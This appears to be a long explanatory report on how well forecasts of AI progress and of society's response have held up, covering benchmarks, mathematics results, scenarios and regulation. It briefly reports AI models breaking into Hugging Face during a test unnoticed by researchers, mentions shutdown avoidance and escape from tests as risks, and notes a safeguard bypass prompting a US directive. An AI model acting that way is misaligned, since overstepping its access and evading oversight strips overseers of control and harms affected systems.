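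They also put the chance that OpenAI would raise the risk ratings it gives its models at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy (acting independently, for example by improving itself or avoiding shutdown) and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. It dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before anyone could score it. The average squared error on the three is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 a person would get by answering 50% every time.

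Three questions are far too few to show that forecasters lack skill. The weapons forecast failed because respondents argued only that AI was unlikely to invent a truly new threat, even though OpenAI would also raise the rating if a model gave meaningful help to people with only basic training. Epoch AI says GPT-5.2 appears to have met that second condition.

### Two points aren't always the same distance

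One common error is to assume that each extra percentage point on a test is equally hard to gain. Scores often follow an S-curve, so forecasters can use log-odds instead of percentages. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

A score of 2% has odds of 2 to 98, or log-odds of −3.89. A score of 4% has log-odds of −3.18, which is 0.71 higher.

| Change in score | Percentage points | Step in log-odds |
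|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 12% | 2 | 0.20 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 0.81 |
| 50% to 60% | 10 | 0.41 |
| 80% to 90% | 10 | 0.81 |

A model that has gone from 2% to 4% has therefore improved almost as much as one that has gone from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees the first change and expects the next model to go from 10% to 12% will greatly underestimate progress. Benjamin Todd (2026) lists this among his own mistakes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

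The scale also changes which errors look large. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast was 7 percentage points too high on SWE-bench Verified and almost 13 points too low on OSWorld. In log-odds, the errors are nearly equal, at 0.55 and 0.57.

The best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% in late 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025. Extending that rise at the same number of percentage points a year gives about 70% for September 2026. Extending it as a straight line in log-odds gives about 90%, much closer to the 94% that Todd reports for that month. But if the line starts from o3's 24%, announced only weeks after the 2% reading, the log-odds forecast falls to 55%. Converting scores to log-odds corrects for the shape of the curve, but a forecaster still has to choose which past rate of progress to extend.

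### LEAP's first results

Todd, who writes about AI, joined LEAP in August 2025. His article compares forecasts by company leaders, researchers, superforecasters and the public over the previous 18 months, and he also grades his own. He had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so a finding that nearly everyone underestimated the pace of progress supports his case. But he acknowledges his misses, and most of his comparisons use public numbers.

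He forecast that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, higher than most of the panel expected. The best score had already reached about 40% by the end of 2025. Epoch AI corrected faulty problems in June 2026, which makes the 94% score from September harder to compare, but the correction can't explain why his 2026 forecast was too low, because the score had passed 32% at least six months earlier.

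The results for LiveCodeBench Pro, the hard programming test, are uncertain because sources report different scores. The Forecasting Research Institute says OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the experts' 2030 forecast of 33% soon after the survey closed, but Todd gives a best score of 53% by the end of 2025. The two figures may refer to different problem sets, since the site regularly replaces its problems.

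The 33% comes from a set of only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, so the margin of error is about 24 percentage points either way. According to a note below the Institute's post, the four best earlier models had each solved just one problem, and three between them. GPT-5.2 therefore added only two problems to those that some model could already solve. The experts' 14% forecast for 2026 was clearly too low, but beating it by three problems doesn't prove that AI programming is four years ahead of schedule.

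By 8 May, the early version of Mythos had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on METR's 80% time horizon. That exceeded the public's median LEAP forecast for the end of 2026, which was 3 hours according to the Forecasting Research Institute, but not the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours or the superforecasters' 3.5 hours. Todd had predicted 6 hours and thinks that is on track.

Scoring forecasts before their deadlines will count too many underestimates, even if forecasters err equally often in both directions. The record score on a benchmark can only go up, so a forecast for 2030 that is too low may be proved wrong in 2026, while one that is too high can't be proved wrong until 2030. This weakens Todd's general conclusion somewhat, though the forecasts in the tournament and the AI Digest survey had reached their deadlines and were also mostly underestimates.

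### The Millennium Prize Problems

Forecasters were furthest off on original mathematics. According to Todd, the median researcher in ESPAI's December 2024 round expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that in 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. Todd's own estimate was 7% by the end of 2027.

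On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claimed the first solution to the problem, which is whether the equations for a smoothly flowing fluid can break down, with the fluid's speed rising to infinity in a finite time. OpenAI's system of about 10,000 AI agents found that they can. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the result as a solution but noted that it was controversial. In one dispute, over credit, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on drafts he had kept in its coding tool. The company denied this.

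The proof came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. But a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean version doesn't match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code probably does contain a valid solution. The Clay Institute said the problem had "apparently been settled" and promised an unhurried review. In October, OpenAI claimed progress on a second Millennium problem, Yang–Mills, but it is withholding the 1,147-page proof, so that claim can't yet count for or against any forecast.

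Stronger evidence came in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude and published it as 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's library of mathematics, and the organisation that develops Lean certified both the proof and the statement it proves. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they used several independent checking programs.

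They had to check the statement separately because a flawless proof of the wrong statement would also pass. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools matched Alpöge's theorem to the standard version in the library. Nobody has read the whole proof, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes the computer check as the closest thing to confirmation available for now. To qualify for the prize, a solution must have been in print for two years and have won general acceptance, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, and the Clay Institute hasn't decided how its rules apply to AI.

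The event in LEAP's question has therefore very probably happened, some 14 years before the deadline. The median expert gave it a 60% chance of happening by the end of 2040. If the chance is the same each year, that implies about 6% a year, or roughly 7% by November 2026. By that forecast, the event was about as surprising as the olympiad gold was to the experts in the 2022 tournament.

How badly the 2054 forecast failed depends on how much human help the question allows. Alpöge has said that he steered the work towards a promising approach and that Claude then made advances beyond the mathematics he had mastered. If AI has to find the solution by itself, the Navier–Stokes result is the better test, but mathematicians are still evaluating it.

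A few people did anticipate this. In January 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company and a group of mathematicians could be within a year and a half of solving a Millennium problem. Many LEAP panellists with high forecasts cited his statement, while those with low forecasts mostly ignored it or dismissed it as publicity. Hassabis was nearly right about the date, although other companies announced the solutions. Todd also credits Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who made a prediction about mathematics in July 2025 that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

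Some optimistic forecasts were also wrong. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of predictions by named people, reports that Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem during 2025.

### *AI 2027* and other scenarios

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the pace of AI progress in 2025 with the pace predicted in *AI 2027*. For example, if something that the scenario placed ten months after publication took 20 months, progress was moving at half the predicted pace. Across the measurable predictions, progress was about 65% as fast as predicted overall.

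That figure depends on how the project averages the predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports 58% to 66% when predictions are grouped into categories, and a mean of 75% and a median of 84% when they are taken individually. The project considers the lower range more reliable.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, its takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of through 2027. The scenario was published in April 2025 and put the takeoff 21 to 33 months later, which becomes 32 to 51 months when divided by 0.65. This assumes a constant pace. The project expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which, leaving aside any help from AI in AI research, would delay the takeoff further.

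One of the largest errors was about how much AI speeds up programmers. The AI Futures Project explained that the scenario's estimate for early 2025 was too high because METR hadn't yet published an experiment in which AI tools slowed experienced developers down. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, the project said the low grade here mostly reflects a correction to that starting estimate, not slower growth since then.

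Revenue, by contrast, has grown faster than forecast. *AI 2027* had the leading company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic's figure at about $65 billion. He also cites a later estimate by the project that events overall have moved 70% to 90% as quickly as in the scenario. That is a good record so far for a scenario that many readers considered extreme. But the project is grading its own predictions, and most of the boldest are for 2027.

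Ramez Naam disputes that record in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI show it completing much shorter tasks in real research than *AI 2027* or extensions of METR's trend suggest. By his account, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. His argument is a reasonable warning that forecasts can be right about benchmarks and still overstate what AI can do in real work, which is messier than a test that a computer can mark. However, he had little data from Anthropic, where METR found the clearest signs of acceleration.

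Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls it almost entirely correct, though Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, is Kokotajlo's co-author. Two of the errors Alexander lists were events that happened sooner than Kokotajlo predicted. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022 rather than mid-2024, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022 rather than 2025.

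*Situational Awareness* (2026) is a scorecard for the 2024 essay of the same name, in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three major predictions as on track and one, that openly available models would fade, as clearly wrong. The other four are still open or too early to judge.

### Company leaders

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions. By early September, it had settled five of its 11 entries, and only the prediction of an olympiad gold medal had come true. Heads of AI companies made three of the four failed predictions.

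Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Fourteen months later, Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's approved code, and few companies use AI for coding as heavily. Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". *2025 in AI predictions* rates this mostly false, but notes that it is hard to judge because AI is brilliant at some things and poor at others. Sam Altman suggested that AI agents might join the workforce in 2025.

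Musk's "probably" and Altman's "might" make it hard to judge how wrong they were, since an event with a 60% chance fails to happen 40% of the time. The Ledger also selects the most attention-grabbing claims, so its score of one in five isn't representative of what company leaders predict. Even so, all three failed predictions were too early, and all three men had companies to promote.

Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders promise within six months tends to happen in six to 18 months. Amodei's prediction roughly fits, at least inside his own company. The rule is less helpful for longer promises, because applying the same ratio to a promise of AGI in two years gives a range of two to six years.

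The other failed prediction in the Ledger is Geoffrey Hinton's. He said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. In an interview quoted by Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), Hinton said he was wrong because cheaper readings led hospitals to carry out more scans, and because he had based his idea of the job on one former student who only interpreted images and never talked to patients.

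Hinton's error was only partly about capability. He expected AI to interpret scans sooner than it did, though by his estimate regulators have now approved about a hundred AI systems for that task. He was also wrong about what would happen to radiologists, and knowing more about neural networks wouldn't have helped him avoid that mistake.

### Short-term accuracy and long-term dates

The evidence so far doesn't suggest that the people who best predicted 2025 also have the best date for AGI. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no relationship between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about risks by 2100. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI after 2030 were only slightly more accurate than those who expected it sooner, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

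Both results come from questions that resolved within a few years, and many people gave similar answers to those questions. Two forecasters can also agree on every test score but disagree on when AGI will arrive, because they interpret the tests differently. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who had a median date for AGI of about 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is several decades away. Erdil doesn't base his later date on slower benchmark progress, so high scores in 2026 don't refute it.

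Ajeya Cotra made the most influential forecast of the early 2020s. In 2020, she estimated how much computing power AGI would need, partly by comparison with the human brain, and how quickly developers would get it. Her central date for AGI was in the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, by Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, argues that her main assumptions have held up remarkably well, including the idea that more computing power would drive progress, but that her date was about 20 years too late.

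A modest error in a growth rate can do this. Suppose AGI needs a trillion times more effective compute than today's systems have. A forecaster who expects effective compute to grow fourfold a year would predict AGI in 20 years, and one who expects tenfold growth would predict it in 12. Both would be right that compute matters and will keep growing. An error of a factor of a million in the amount needed would move the date by another six to ten years, and no result from the first few years would reveal it. Alexander's 20-year figure is also a comparison with current forecasts, since nobody knows the true date yet.

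Near-term results are more useful for testing the reasons behind a forecast date than the date itself. If someone expected human-level AI in 2060 because they thought machines wouldn't do original mathematics until the 2050s, earlier success in mathematics removes that reason, and they ought to revise the date. But even a machine's proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be very weak evidence against a 2060 forecast based on the clumsiness of robots.

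A more direct comparison will be possible in 2030. One question in the 2022 tournament was whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

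## Do experts expect governments and the public to keep pace?

Experts disagree about whether society will keep up with AI. In the spring of 2026, the median expert on the LEAP panel saw an even chance that a major government would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The same experts thought rapid progress would make a global catastrophe several times more likely, and the main reason they gave was that it leaves less time to adapt. In late 2024, as many researchers preferred faster progress as slower progress.

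### The pacing problem

Law tends to change more slowly than technology, which writers on technology policy call the pacing problem. A legislature has to notice a new technology, agree that it needs rules, write them and give companies time to comply, all while the technology keeps changing.

If all this takes three years and the length of task that AI can complete doubles every seven months, as METR originally estimated, that length will grow about 35-fold between the start of work on the rules and the date they apply. If it doubles every 4.25 months, the middle of the AI Futures Project's later range, it will grow about 350-fold.

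Neither case involves an acceleration in progress. On a smooth path, a law that takes three years to pass is always the same number of doublings behind, so legislators could in principle write rules for the systems they expect by then. If progress speeds up while they are drafting, even those rules will be out of date.

Technical standards also lag behind the technology. Most standards for managing AI risk were written for narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). AI also changes too quickly for scientists to reach a stable consensus, and emerging safety practices for the most advanced systems often fit poorly with established risk management. Writing standards faster wouldn't fully solve this, because people first have to agree on what to measure.

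In 17 of their 25 interviews, Field and colleagues found what they call adaptation lag, the fear that AI will develop faster than people can understand or control it. They recruited some interviewees because of their published work on self-improving AI, so the worry may be less common among AI researchers in general.

The pacing problem applies mostly to new rules. A government that already has broad powers can use them within days, as the United States did in June 2026.

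### No fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that no event short of AGI itself will make people agree that AGI is close. His argument is about people's willingness to act, so it would apply even if legislatures could pass laws quickly.

He begins with a 1968 psychology experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. Of eight groups of three real students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. If each student had acted independently with a 75% chance of responding, someone would have responded in about 98% of such groups.

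The usual explanation is that each student looked to the others for a cue while trying to look calm. A fire alarm solves this problem, even though it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

Yudkowsky thinks every sign of approaching AGI will be ambiguous, like the smoke. When a machine does something that seemed to require general intelligence, people can always conclude that the task was easier than they had thought. Many concluded this about chess after the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. They had good reason to, since Deep Blue's methods were of little use for anything else.

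Yudkowsky also doesn't trust experts to judge how far away a technology is. He argues that not knowing how to build something feels the same whether it is two years away or fifty. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. These examples are hand-picked, and Yudkowsky accepts that other people said "fifty years" and were right.

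So far, events have mostly supported him. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists feats that people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI, including winning at Go and passing a Turing test, and says AI has achieved them without convincing most people that AGI is near. The same page suggests that a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad could have been an alarm if people had agreed on it beforehand. AI reached that standard in 2025. Even in October 2026, some researchers in the Cybernews survey thought AGI already existed, while 3.9% said it was impossible, according to Playtech.

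But Yudkowsky's argument is about agreement on when AGI will arrive, and governments often act without such agreement. An official can restrict a model that helps hackers without having any opinion about AGI. A warning shot might therefore provoke a strong response even if it doesn't lead people to agree that AGI is near.

Yudkowsky also doubts that a shock would produce a *good* response. He proposes a "law of continued failure", which says that an institution that badly mishandled earlier signs won't suddenly become competent after the next one. This is more a rule of thumb than a law, and it would be hard to test without first agreeing on which institutions have failed. A public panic alone wouldn't contradict it. Yudkowsky thought one might happen, but expected it to focus on relatively minor dangers and to be unrelated to how close AGI really was.

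One reader of the essay replied that people leave a building when an alarm rings because they have practised doing so since childhood. On this view, society could prepare its response to a warning sign before the sign appears. This is the idea behind red lines, which are limits that should trigger a strong response from companies or governments once AI crosses them.

Field and colleagues' interviewees were split on whether red lines are a good idea. One forecasting researcher said the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger it is meant to prevent. A score on a particular test is easy to check but may not matter much, whereas "autonomous self-improvement" is closer to what people fear but very hard to measure. Others thought a line set too early would block useful work and one set too late would be useless. Almost all interviewees favoured some form of transparency,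 such as making companies report how much of their AI research they have automated.

### Progress inside companies

Governments can't respond to progress they don't know about. Field and colleagues report that most of their interviewees expected more secrecy about advanced research models, but of the 20 who clearly answered the question, only half expected companies to keep such models internal. A fifth expected public release, and the rest gave mixed answers.

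The main reason for secrecy, mentioned in 12 interviews, was that releasing a model that speeds up AI research would also help competitors. In ten interviews, researchers said that companies might get more value from scarce computing power by using it for their own research than by serving customers. But in ten interviews, researchers argued that companies need revenue to satisfy their investors and so can't hold a good model back. In seven, researchers expected government intervention to prevent secrecy, and one thought the FBI would raid a company that tried it.

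Anthropic already uses a model it says it won't release, called "Model 2", for coding and producing data, and considers it more powerful than Mythos, according to Sentinel, a forecasting group. The model is only partly secret, because Anthropic has disclosed that it exists and METR was able to examine the company's internal data in the autumn of 2026. But a government would still depend on what the company chose to disclose.

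Companies can also miss what their own systems do. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the researchers running the test didn't know it was happening, as Insider.gr reports.

### Reasons to expect a response

One of the two main arguments that society will keep up is that adoption is slow. If Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are right that AI will take decades to spread through the economy, regulators will have decades to watch it and correct mistakes. This is a good reason to expect time to adapt to changes in jobs, medicine or education. It is less reassuring about an AI agent that escapes from a company's test, because the agent can do damage before anyone has adopted it.

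The other argument is that visible incidents provoke action. According to Insider.gr's account of the Bloomberg article, people who fear an AI catastrophe seemed to be losing the public argument for most of the previous two years, but the incidents of summer 2026 may have brought their fears into public awareness.

How people expect governments and the public to respond to AI can affect their estimates of its risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project with 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about the danger from AI. Six of the more worried participants lowered their estimates during the project. Three of the six said this was partly because policymakers and the public had paid more attention to AI risk since the release of GPT-4. Three people are too few to establish a trend, but these three had evidently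 expected the issue to get less attention than it did.

Governments have also started to collect evidence together. Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) wrote the International AI Safety Report with advice from a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. A shared report can help governments understand a problem faster, but they still have to agree on what to do about it.

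The two views lead to different predictions.

| | If society lags | If society responds |
|---|---|---|
| After an alarming incident | Attention fades or leads only to a narrow fix | Governments place lasting limits on developers |
| As AGI approaches | Researchers still disagree about whether it is close | Agreement grows as AI takes over more work |
| When new abilities appear | Companies use them before regulators know about them | Regulators learn of them early enough to act |
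| When new rules take effect | Companies have already replaced the systems they cover | Those systems are not yet in wide use |

Both could be partly right. For example, governments might respond quickly to AI-assisted hacking and still fail to notice that AI had taken over most AI research.

### LEAP's forecasts of harm and regulation

In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that, by 2030, the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release because of safety concerns. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028 and 75% by 2034. These forecasts come from LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, before the Hugging Face incident.

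Panellists who expected an early restriction pointed out that Anthropic had chosen to withhold its Mythos model, which they saw as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. They also cited powers under the EU's AI Act that would take effect in August 2026. Those who expected a later restriction thought companies' own restraint would make government action less necessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may release it.

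It is hard to tell from the forecast whether governments will keep pace. A single restricted release would be enough for a "yes", even if companies released many other dangerous models without checks. A "no" could mean that governments were too slow, or that companies held back their most dangerous models themselves.

The panel also estimated the chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The median was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. The panellists most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

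Both experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031 and a 50% chance that it will come by 2035. Multiplying these by the experts' 62% chance of such an event gives about a 16% chance by 2031 and 31% by 2035. The comparison is rough because these medians come from separate questions, but the experts' 50% chance of a restricted release by 2030 is far higher, so they apparently don't think governments will wait for a major disaster. Smaller incidents could also provoke a restriction, and the Hugging Face break-in caused alarm without killing anyone.

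### The directive of 12 June 2026

Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers in response. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier AI model.

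Fable 5 and Mythos 5 used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was the general version, with safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had some safeguards removed and went to a limited group of users. Anthropic said the government was concerned about a possible way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use the model to find weaknesses in software.

LEAP's question was about restricting a system's *initial release*. Anthropic had released Fable 5 widely earlier that week, according to *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore decided that the directive didn't count, and said it would watch for government action on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and related models.

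That decision follows the question's wording, but it leaves out a drastic intervention. Withdrawing a model from people who already use it can disrupt them more than delaying its release would. The order also fits what some panellists predicted, a later restriction, because the government restricted access to a product that was already available.

The directive is evidence against a simple version of the pacing problem, because the government used existing powers within days of the release, before any known disaster. But it is weaker evidence that governments can respond well at that speed. According to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and it objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Two days earlier, the company had itself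 called for giving the government the power to block models with unacceptable risks.

The government's motives are also uncertain. It was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It is therefore hard to tell from the directive how the government would treat another company with the same safety problem.

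### Speed and catastrophe

In its ninth wave, LEAP also asked panellists about a far worse event, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. They gave one set of probabilities assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and another assuming rapid progress. The table shows the experts' medians.

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
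|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The Institute describes the difference as roughly fivefold, which holds for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the risk under rapid progress is more than twelve times as high. Most of the added risk still comes after 2030. Rapid progress adds about 0.9 percentage points by 2030 and eight by 2100.

In their written explanations, optimistic and pessimistic panellists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. Suppose that at the present pace, AI would take five years to go from being able to cause a serious accident to being able to cause a global catastrophe. A government that needed three years after the accident to pass and apply a law would finish in time. If progress were three times as fast, the five years would shrink to 20 months, and the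 same law would come too late.

The panellists disagreed about whether a catastrophe on this scale was plausible. Some expected earlier, smaller events to lead to protective rules. Their optimism therefore depends partly on how governments respond, and a sudden acceleration would undermine it by leaving less time between those events and a catastrophe.

Rapid progress could also weaken the governments that would have to respond. Under that scenario, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that at least two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. Some panellists argued that rapid progress would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression.

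The experts also forecast that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI would rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 with slow AI progress, or to $70 billion with rapid progress.

These comparisons don't fully isolate the effect of speed. A panellist told to imagine rapid progress may also imagine weaker regulation or a tense race between countries, and raise her estimate for those reasons.

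### What pace do researchers want?

Researchers who expect governments to fall behind can still want AI to advance faster, perhaps because they think the benefits outweigh the risks. ESPAI asks respondents what global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. In the December 2024 round, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one, according to Portfolio.

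Despite the even split, the share who wanted a "much slower" pace rose from 5% in 2023 to 9% in 2024. In 2023, about three times as many respondents (15.6%) wanted a "much faster" pace as wanted a "much slower" one, according to The Decoder.

In the 2024 round, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Only 34% wanted AI progress to be slower, so at least some who saw this risk must have preferred the current pace or a faster one. Many more, 72%, wanted more research on AI safety.

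Those answers predate the incidents of 2026. Playtech reports that almost 40% of the 103 researchers in the October 2026 Cybernews survey wanted development of the most advanced systems slowed. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes what appears to be the same survey and says more than half favoured slowing or stopping that development. These results could reflect a real change since 2024, but the Cybernews sample is tiny, and Cybernews asked about the most advanced systems, while ESPAI asked about AI development in general.

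### Too much regulation or too little?

People's answers to whether regulation will go far enough depend on both how much regulation they want and how much they expect. The Pew Research Center put such a question to 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and to 1,013 AI experts, all authors or presenters at AI conferences, between August and October that year. Pew published the two surveys in April 2025, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives their details.

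Among both the experts and the public, more people worried that the US government wouldn't go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. The two groups disagreed about much else, and the experts were evidently optimistic about AI without being confident in its regulators. For example, 73% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 23% of the public.

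In a separate 2025 survey of only the public, across all 50 US states, 41% thought federal regulation wouldn't go far enough, 27% thought it would go too far, and more than a third were unsure. With so many people unsure, opinion could still move a long way in either direction after a major incident.

Americans also have little faith in their government's ability to manage AI. In an Ipsos survey of 30 countries from March and April 2025, only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed. The average was 54%, and Singapore's share was 81%. Many of the leading AI companies are American, so even people in other countries who trust their own government may depend on decisions made in the United States.

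### Who is responsible for the risks?

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts who should deal with AI's dangers. The study, led by researchers at MIT and elsewhere, used the Delphi method, in which experts rate each risk anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their ratings. The panel came from 37 countries and went through three rounds in late 2025, according to IDM (2026), an Australian trade publication.

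The experts considered users of AI and the general public the most vulnerable. They assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to "governance actors", meaning governments, regulators and standards bodies. This is an opinion about who *should* act, not a prediction that they will. It does suggest why action might be delayed, since a company has less incentive to prevent harm that falls mostly on other people. Saeri and colleagues recommend measures such as liability and compulsory insurance to make companies pay for more of that harm.

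The MIT study's experts also judged 18 of 24 types of risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. This is not directly comparable with LEAP's forecast of 1% even under rapid progress, because the definitions are very different. The MIT study defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Its financial threshold is close to that of LEAP's major harm event, which LEAP's experts gave about a 16% chance of happening by 2031.

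Even so, the MIT figures look high. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 85%. The combined chance is lower when risks overlap, as they do here, since one AI-assisted cyberattack could count under several headings. The scale may also have raised the answers, because experts divided their probability among five levels of severity. Someone with no idea who divided it evenly would give 20% to the worst level.

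The experts then assumed that companies and governments had adopted practical, cost-effective measures against the risks. Every estimate fell, but five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. In their view, a reasonably prompt response would help but would not be enough.

Saeri and colleagues also warn of an "accountability sink", in which so many organisations share responsibility that none of them takes it. If an AI error shut down a power grid, for example, the grid's operator could blame the developer, the developer could blame the operator's settings, and the regulator could say its rules covered neither of them.

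## How accurate have predictions of the social response been?

Predictions of how the public and governments would react to AI have a mixed record. People who follow AI closely expected Americans to start naming it as a leading national problem sooner than they have. Cautious predictions about regulation, for example that it would stay voluntary or arrive late, have been more accurate, though few people seem to have foreseen how much governments would do in 2023. The incidents of summer 2026 led companies to pause some of their own work within weeks, but there is little sign so far that the incidents led to binding rules.

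### The 2% forecast

The most clearly scored prediction comes from a question in the AI Digest survey of forecasts for the end of 2025, which asked what share of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The share had been about 0.4% in late 2024. The median forecast was 2%, a roughly fivefold increase, but Epoch AI puts the result at about 0.625%, an increase of about half.

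A few respondents forecast more than 5%, some because they thought job losses and fears about AI safety would make public attention spike. The latest estimate for the same question on Metaculus, *What percentage of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement*, was 1.15%, which was closer but still nearly double the result.

The forecasts refer to a category in Gallup's regular poll of American adults. Interviewers ask an open question about the most important problem facing the country, and Gallup sorts the answers into categories. People can name more than one problem, so the percentages add up to more than 100. The table combines the trend since November 2025 from Gallup (2026), the July results from Gallup (2026) and later readings from Gallup's *Most Important Problem*.

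| Month | Share naming computers or technology |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | under 0.5% |
| December 2025 | 1% |
| January to March 2026 | under 0.5% each month |
| April 2026 | 1% |
| May to July 2026 | under 0.5% each month |
| August and September 2026 | 1% each month |

The forecast was still too high nine months after its deadline. Gallup rounds to whole numbers, so a reading of 1% could be from 0.5% to 1.5%. Even if every reading from January to September 2026 was as high as the rounding allows, the average would have been only about 0.8%.

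Gallup prints an asterisk for anything under 0.5%, so whoever scores the forecast has to replace it with a number. The result of 0.625% would be the average of four months if two were at 1% and the other two were counted as 0.25%. Counting asterisks as 0.25% also gives exactly 0.625% for June to September 2026.

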